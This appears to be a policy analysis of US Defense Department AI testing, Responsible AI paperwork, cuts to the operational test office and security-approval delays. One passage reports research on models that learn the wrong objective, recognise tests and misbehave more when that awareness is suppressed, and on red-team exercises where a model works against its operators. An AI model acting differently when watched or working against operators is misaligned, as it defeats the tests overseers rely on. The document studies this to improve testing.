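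Probasco would keep the terms "responsible" and "traceable". NIST's terms don't capture the way military commanders answer for their judgment, and the Defense Department can require its users to understand a system, whereas NIST can only advise. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "appropriate understanding" and which service members need it.

Her evidence is a comparison of definitions, with examples. It shows convincingly that the principles are hard to test against, but it doesn't show how often this has led to a poor test or a delay. She also warned that good definitions can't prevent disaster if teams treat risk management as box-checking.

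The department has kept its five principles, though the CDAO now publishes a lexicon of AI terms. The January 2026 AI strategy accepts some risk of "imperfect alignment" but, as *Off Target* points out, does not define alignment. The CDAO's lexicon defines it as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values, while *Off Target* uses it to mean that a system pursues its intended objectives. These two definitions would require different tests.

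### CNAS on testing

CNAS takes no institutional positions, so its publications give their authors' views. Wallin's main work on this subject is *Safe and Effective*, a March 2025 report that CNAS (2025) condensed into eight recommendations. He wants testing to be agile and repeated, with operators and developers working together from early in a program. In the dogfighting trial, pilots brought in earlier could have warned that they would not trust some of the software's maneuvers.

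Several other recommendations would help testers. Contracts would require suppliers to share more about how they design their systems, which could help address the Air Force's complaint to GAO that proprietary models are opaque. The department would provide common, validated simulation tools and broaden its test safety policies to cover AI and autonomy. Program offices, testers and operators would talk early and often, and developers would make their systems explainable to operators from the start. Wallin also asked for rigorous, testable metrics for compliance with the Responsible AI principles.

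He does not want every system to go through the same tests. At the report's launch he worried about "getting bogged down in process", and said that an AI tool for human resources should face quite different criteria from a weapon. His remaining recommendation is therefore that the department draw up a list of common characteristics to identify the systems that raise new concerns, so that testers can concentrate on those.

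Congress has since taken up part of this agenda in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the department to develop standardized frameworks for assessing AI models. But GAO found that the CDAO lacked metrics for Responsible AI, which suggests there has been little progress toward the testable metrics Wallin requested.

Wallin's next report, CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), covers systems that pass their own tests but conflict with one another. In its opening scenario, two drones from different manufacturers approach the same target. One identifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence, and jamming prevents a human from resolving the disagreement. Testing each drone alone might never reveal the problem. Wallin recommends behavioral standards, similar to the procedures human operators learn, along with shared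 simulations and coordinated test policies.

*Off Target*, by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, warns that a system may pass a test because it has learned the wrong objective, one that happens to produce the right behavior under test conditions. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going to the right, a flaw that tests with the coin in its usual place could not have revealed.

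Some language models can also recognize tests. In some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, up from less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic inhibited the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model became more likely to misbehave. The three authors concede that critics have reasonably called some test scenarios unrealistic and that misbehavior has so far been less severe in deployed systems, but they argue that a test result showing no misbehavior is weaker evidence than it appears.

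They recommend test environments that closely imitate real military systems, as cyber ranges do for network defense. Agencies should also run exercises in which a red team plays a model that has access to email or code and works against its operators, to see whether the safeguards catch it. For sensitive uses, agencies should consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another. They also advise against penalizing developers whose models show bad intentions in their written reasoning, because penalties could encourage training that hides the evidence.

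### Cuts to the operational test office

Realistic tests need people to plan and review them, and in 2025 the Pentagon cut back an office that does this for weapons, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The office, which Congress created in 1983, is separate from the CDAO and independently assesses whether weapons, with or without AI, work as intended.

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. He estimated savings of $300 million a year. The order cut the civilian workforce from 126 positions, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number had risen to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its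 own oversight* (2026). The office also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which could make it harder for the office to keep up with AI.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 30, 2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Military Times reports that the office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Part of that drop came not from the cuts but from programs that had finished testing, merged with others or ended.

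As of February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track for new weapons. In fiscal year 2024 the office had received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of such efforts. The military services may still test the other 95 or so, but without the office's independent review. Its staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the fast track to avoid some operational and live-fire testing requirements.

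GAO made no formal recommendations. It suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of fast-track programs, because the office's formal mandate does not cover them. It also reported a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but did not report any confirmed cases.

### Too few testers or too many requirements

If AI projects wait a long time for testing, the cause may be too few testers rather than too many requirements. There is good evidence of a shortage. The CDAO's 2024 slides list testers' lack of AI knowledge first among the key problems, and the Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the department, called for a trained testing workforce and modern test infrastructure. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but War on the Rocks reports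 no matching growth in evaluation staff or infrastructure.

It is harder to show that the shortage causes delays. GAO's June report measured lost oversight capacity but did not measure delays. An overworked reviewer can hold up a program, but a program that leaves the oversight list no longer has to wait for that reviewer. The 2025 cuts may therefore have sped up some programs while reducing scrutiny of them.

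The requirements themselves probably account for some of the time testing takes. If a human resources tool has to pass tests meant for a weapon, as Wallin fears, more testers would shorten the queue but leave the unnecessary tests in place. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists testing requirements as one of eight bottlenecks, which also include technical problems, bureaucracy and cultural inertia.

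Testing itself accounts for some of the time. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says that testing and risk assessment typically take significantly longer than the timescales of four recent contracts for commercial frontier models. Testers may also get involved too late. GAO has recommended that they help shape acquisition strategies, when changes are still cheap. The department agreed but had not finished revising its policies by March 2026.

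To tell these causes apart, the department would have to record how long each program waits for a tester, how long the tests take and which requirement each test serves. Without such records, the shortage of testers explains thin oversight better than it explains long waits.

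## How much time the processes cost programs

CDAO officials argue that Responsible AI gets systems into use sooner. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy treats slow approvals as a military risk. Both views could be right, because they are mostly about different processes. Security approval for new software often takes many months. Responsible AI paperwork seems to take hours or days of work, but no one appears to have published a measurement of how long it delays a program.

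### Why early risk work might save time

Part of the CDAO's argument, as GAO summarizes the Pathway, is that people hesitate to adopt AI when they are uncertain about it, and that Responsible AI speeds adoption by reducing that uncertainty. If a commander doubts a target-recognition tool and leaves it switched off, the program gains nothing by delivering it early.

The Toolkit's records are also meant to help with later legal and security reviews, and DoD describes the gates as flexible points of connection to those reviews. If a project comes under scrutiny, the team can quickly show how it looked for risks and what it did about them. Johnson adds that building in Responsible AI from the start avoids later problems, which are usually more expensive to fix.

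This is plausible, but it depends on whether reviewers want what the Toolkit produces. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a CSET study of security approvals, reports that the Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, the senior leaders who grant an authority to operate. They do not all use the same processes or paperwork, and they more readily approve a package that "looks right" to them, however secure the system actually is. A Toolkit file in an unfamiliar format might not help much.

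The CDAO knew about the overlap. *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit* (Brooks, 2024) listed reconciling the Toolkit with other required documents as future work. Until the CDAO reconciles them, a team may have to answer similar questions twice.

### What the January 2026 strategy orders

In his January 9 strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth describes military AI as a race. He argues that commercial models improve so quickly that the department can't rely on ones that are months or years old. He tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI.

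A former intelligence officer told Carroll about critical software fixes that were waiting for an authority to operate. The officer "firmly believed" that the software was the reason a number of civilians had died. This is one person's belief about an unnamed system, but it shows why waiting isn't automatically safe, since the old version stays in use while reviewers examine the new one.

Hegseth set several deadlines:

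- *30 days*: Each military department, combatant command, agency and field activity names at least three projects to follow the strategy's seven "Pace-Setting Projects".
- *90 days*: The CDAO sets benchmarks for model objectivity.
- *180 days*: The acquisition chief puts standard "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services.
- *Six months*: The seven projects hold their first demonstrations with the users who will take over the systems.

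He also told the CDAO to deliver the latest models to users within 30 days of their public release. Suppliers' ability to support this is to be a primary criterion for future purchases.

A separate paragraph on "blockers" names data sharing, authorities to operate, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring, along with other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding. Hegseth ordered the research and engineering chief to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements not set by statute and escalate other obstacles. He also wants faster reciprocity, in which one authorizing official accepts another's approval. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

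The board can't abolish security approval. Federal law requires agencies to run information security programs, and Carroll explains that under this law a government official has to accept the risk of each system. But the board could presumably waive some of the templates and local rules that have been added to the approval process over time.

In another paragraph of the strategy, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth redefines Responsible AI to mean models without suppliers' limits on lawful military use and without ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers. He told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum.

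These complaints concern the content of models and contracts, not delays. The memorandum does not mention the AI Ethical Principles, the Pathway or the Toolkit, and gives no example of a Responsible AI assessment that delayed a program. The "other policies" it lists among the blockers could still include Responsible AI guidance, and the order to align existing guidance allows the CDAO to cut that guidance. But where Hegseth explicitly argues for speed, he refers to security approvals, testing and contracting.

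### What the published figures measure

Neither the Inspector General's evaluation nor Bot Mutiny's and EconoTimes's accounts of GAO's October 2026 review include a measure of delay to programs. The CDAO's Toolkit pilots could have supplied one. In August 2024, Brooks said the Toolkit's priorities included tracking how Responsible AI influences mission success, but no pilot results appear to be public.

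The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* comes closest to giving a program-level figure. In November 2021, the unit published its own Responsible AI guidelines, a set of worksheets for the planning, development and deployment stages of a project. In 2022, 11 technology companies working on prototypes tried them.

The unit roughly estimated that each worksheet would take two to six hours at each stage, varying considerably with a project's risk. One worksheet at each of the three stages would take 6 to 18 hours. The estimate doesn't show how many days passed between receiving a worksheet and getting it accepted. Some companies' first answers were too short to assess, and the unit advised programs to allow time for meetings to review the worksheets.

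The work also took up the time of scarce experts. Each project had a program manager, a technical expert and support from a dedicated Responsible AI team, and the company's engineers had to help with the documents. According to the review, the demand on staff was "considerable", even though the unit had tried to keep the guidelines light. The CDAO's understaffed Responsible AI Division could not give every project in the department that kind of help.

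The Defense Innovation Unit also found that companies with a good grasp of Responsible AI tended to perform better overall. This only weakly supports the CDAO's argument, because a competent company would probably do well at both. The figures also predate the Toolkit. The Toolkit incorporates the unit's worksheets but covers more stages, so a full assessment with it could take longer.

For security approvals, the numbers are much larger but not much firmer. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data on how long an authority to operate takes and found none, either for the whole process or for its individual stages. The available estimates are:

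| Estimate | Source and date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 18 months expected, sometimes 24 | Porchia and Finkenstadt (2025), in *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* | Existing literature and 17 Navy and Air Force interviews from fall 2024 |
| Up to 36 months | A cybersecurity firm's internal survey, in Carroll (August 2026) | 20 projects across several federal organizations |
| As little as 5 weeks | A 2018 source, cited by Porchia and Finkenstadt | The Air Force's fast track |

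The estimates differ partly because people start counting at different points. Program managers count from the contract award, while authorizing officials count from the day they receive a complete package. By then, a program may have spent months finding an official with the right authority and enough time. One Defense Innovation Unit program faced a backlog of more than a year.

Programs that report short approval times usually already have approved infrastructure and know their reviewers. Porchia and Finkenstadt report that applications on one approved platform inherit about 80 percent of their security controls from it. A new model on such a platform might meet Hegseth's 30-day goal, but a new company seeking its first approval almost certainly would not.

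Better data may become available. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires department-wide timelines for these approvals, written reasons for delays, and regular reports to Congress. Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to measure how quickly the seven Pace-Setting Projects deploy their systems. Neither requirement would by itself show how much of the time went to Responsible AI.

### Dividing up a program's calendar

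The Maven Smart System is the best-documented case of fast AI development in the department. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it with at least 21 software and AI companies. The system gathers sensor data, uses computer vision to help soldiers identify targets, and passes strike requests up the chain of command for approval. With it, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people has matched the performance of an Iraq War cell of more than 2,000. The Pentagon has since decided to make it a program of record, according to CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026).

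The Corps worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and production, timed to match its exercises. A separate company tested the software continuously. Probasco identifies institutional conservatism, friction between the intelligence and operations communities, skepticism about the technology and its suppliers, and financial risk for companies as obstacles, but not responsible AI.

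Her study does not break the 90 days down, but its evidence can be sorted by type of work:

| Part of the calendar | Evidence from the Maven Smart System | Charge it to Responsible AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in an assessment | No figure | Yes |
| Waiting at gates | No figure | Yes |
| Testing needed in any case | Built into each 90-day cycle, with no separate figure | No |
| Extra testing done only for Responsible AI | No figure | Yes |
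| Security and legal reviews | No figure | No |
| Contracting | Quick subcontracts for each cycle's goals, with no separate figure | No |

Any Responsible AI work inside a cycle had to fit into the 90 days along with everything else, so it could not have delayed a cycle by many months. Responsible AI work could still have caused delays before a cycle began, or small delays in every cycle. The case is also not evidence of how the Toolkit affects speed, because the Toolkit came out near the end of Probasco's interviews.

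Separating necessary testing from extra testing is hardest, because the "reliable" principle calls for tests that a competent team would run anyway. The hypothetical vehicle-spotting team from the Toolkit walkthrough would need to test its model in snow even if the department had no AI principles, since a tool that mistakes farm trucks for military vehicles doesn't do its job. Responsible AI does add the time spent writing the statement of concern. It also adds the wait for a senior official to accept the remaining risk, if the team would not otherwise have needed that decision.

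Even then, hours of work are not the same as days of delay. If the team fills in its assessment while it waits for a security reviewer, the assessment may not move the fielding date at all. But a ten-minute question can hold up a project for weeks if only one busy official can answer it. A fair count would include only the days when Responsible AI work was what kept the program from moving ahead:

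net delay = days held up by the assessment, gates and extra tests − days saved in later reviews and repairs

The CDAO is in effect claiming that the Toolkit saves programs time overall. To test this, the department could compare similar projects that did and did not use the Toolkit, recording when each project stopped and what it was waiting for. Comparing teams that volunteered to use it with everyone else would be misleading, because well-run teams may be more likely to volunteer. Where a component told GAO that its project had no requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets, those tenets probably haven't added much testing.

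### Delay from missing guidance and failed systems

Removing guidance doesn't necessarily save time, because people also lose time when they don't know what a reviewer expects. In the Defense Innovation Unit's trial, some companies were unsure whether the guidelines were legally binding, which led to unnecessary exchanges with their lawyers. One company hesitated to explain how it checked for bias because it feared revealing secrets about its algorithm. The unit resolved this by promising confidentiality and explaining that it wanted a description of the company's metrics, not its source code.

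A program's schedule would show those exchanges as legal review, but a clearer cover page might have prevented some of them. The unit recommended including Responsible AI work in the initial statement of work so that companies could plan and price it. It also asked the department to specify which outside technical standards companies should follow, since several organizations had published competing ones.

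Security reviews have the same problem on a larger scale. In the survey of 20 projects that Carroll cites, respondents from every project that took more than a year blamed unclear or inaccessible expectations for part of the delay. Porchia and Finkenstadt describe a cybersecurity community that found its policies, written for physical servers, did not cover cloud platforms. The community took six months to identify the gaps and begin addressing them.

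This is one reason to worry about the department's overdue policies and unfinished lines of effort. The order to align all existing AI guidance with the January strategy could add to the uncertainty. While the CDAO revises the guidance, a team may not know whether a document it relied on last year still applies.

Programs also lose time when a system fails in use. Soldiers using the Maven Smart System noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate and told the developers, who quickly improved the algorithm. At other times, operators switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. These problems took relatively little time to handle because developers worked alongside the soldiers and the next cycle always started soon.

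Harper reports that the Army withdrew VECTOR, a tool a soldier had built to help troops prepare for promotion boards. The tool was advertised as able to draw on historic promotion data. Officials said they had pulled it for a "compliance review" and that it did not have access to that sensitive data. A check before release might have caught the false claim, but it would also have taken time.

No one has published a total for time lost this way, and some of it would be hard to notice. The Defense Innovation Unit found that military customers rarely budget for monitoring models after deployment. An unmonitored model's performance can decline for months without anyone counting that time as a delay.

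### The shortened versions of the Toolkit

The CDAO has responded to the burden by letting teams see fewer questions. Brooks acknowledged in 2024 that existing assessment processes "can overwhelm a small team" and gave "lightweight" as one of the Toolkit's design principles. Teams can filter items by role or use Toolkit LITE, which contains only the gates. The web version that Brooks presented had a similar "GATE" filter, which showed only the most essential questions. Johnson's 2025 slides call the short set of questions the "Rapid Deployment Toolkit", which seems to be the same feature under another name.

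The generative AI version of the toolkit adds 33 tools along with new and modified questions, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). But it also has a prescreening guide that helps users decide whether generative AI suits their needs. If it doesn't, finding that out could save the team far more time than any filter would.

A shorter list mainly reduces reading and writing. The remaining gates can still require a team to choose a performance threshold, run a test or find someone willing to accept a risk, and these steps probably take most of the time. A small team without a Responsible AI expert may also be the most likely to miss a problem that the omitted questions would have revealed.

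The Defense Innovation Unit had asked for a quick screening tool that would sort projects by risk before anyone decided how much review each one needed. A low-risk scheduling tool could then skip most of the work, while a targeting system would get the full assessment. Toolkit LITE instead starts both projects with the same gates. In 2024, Brooks still listed tailoring the Toolkit by risk profile as a feature to be added.
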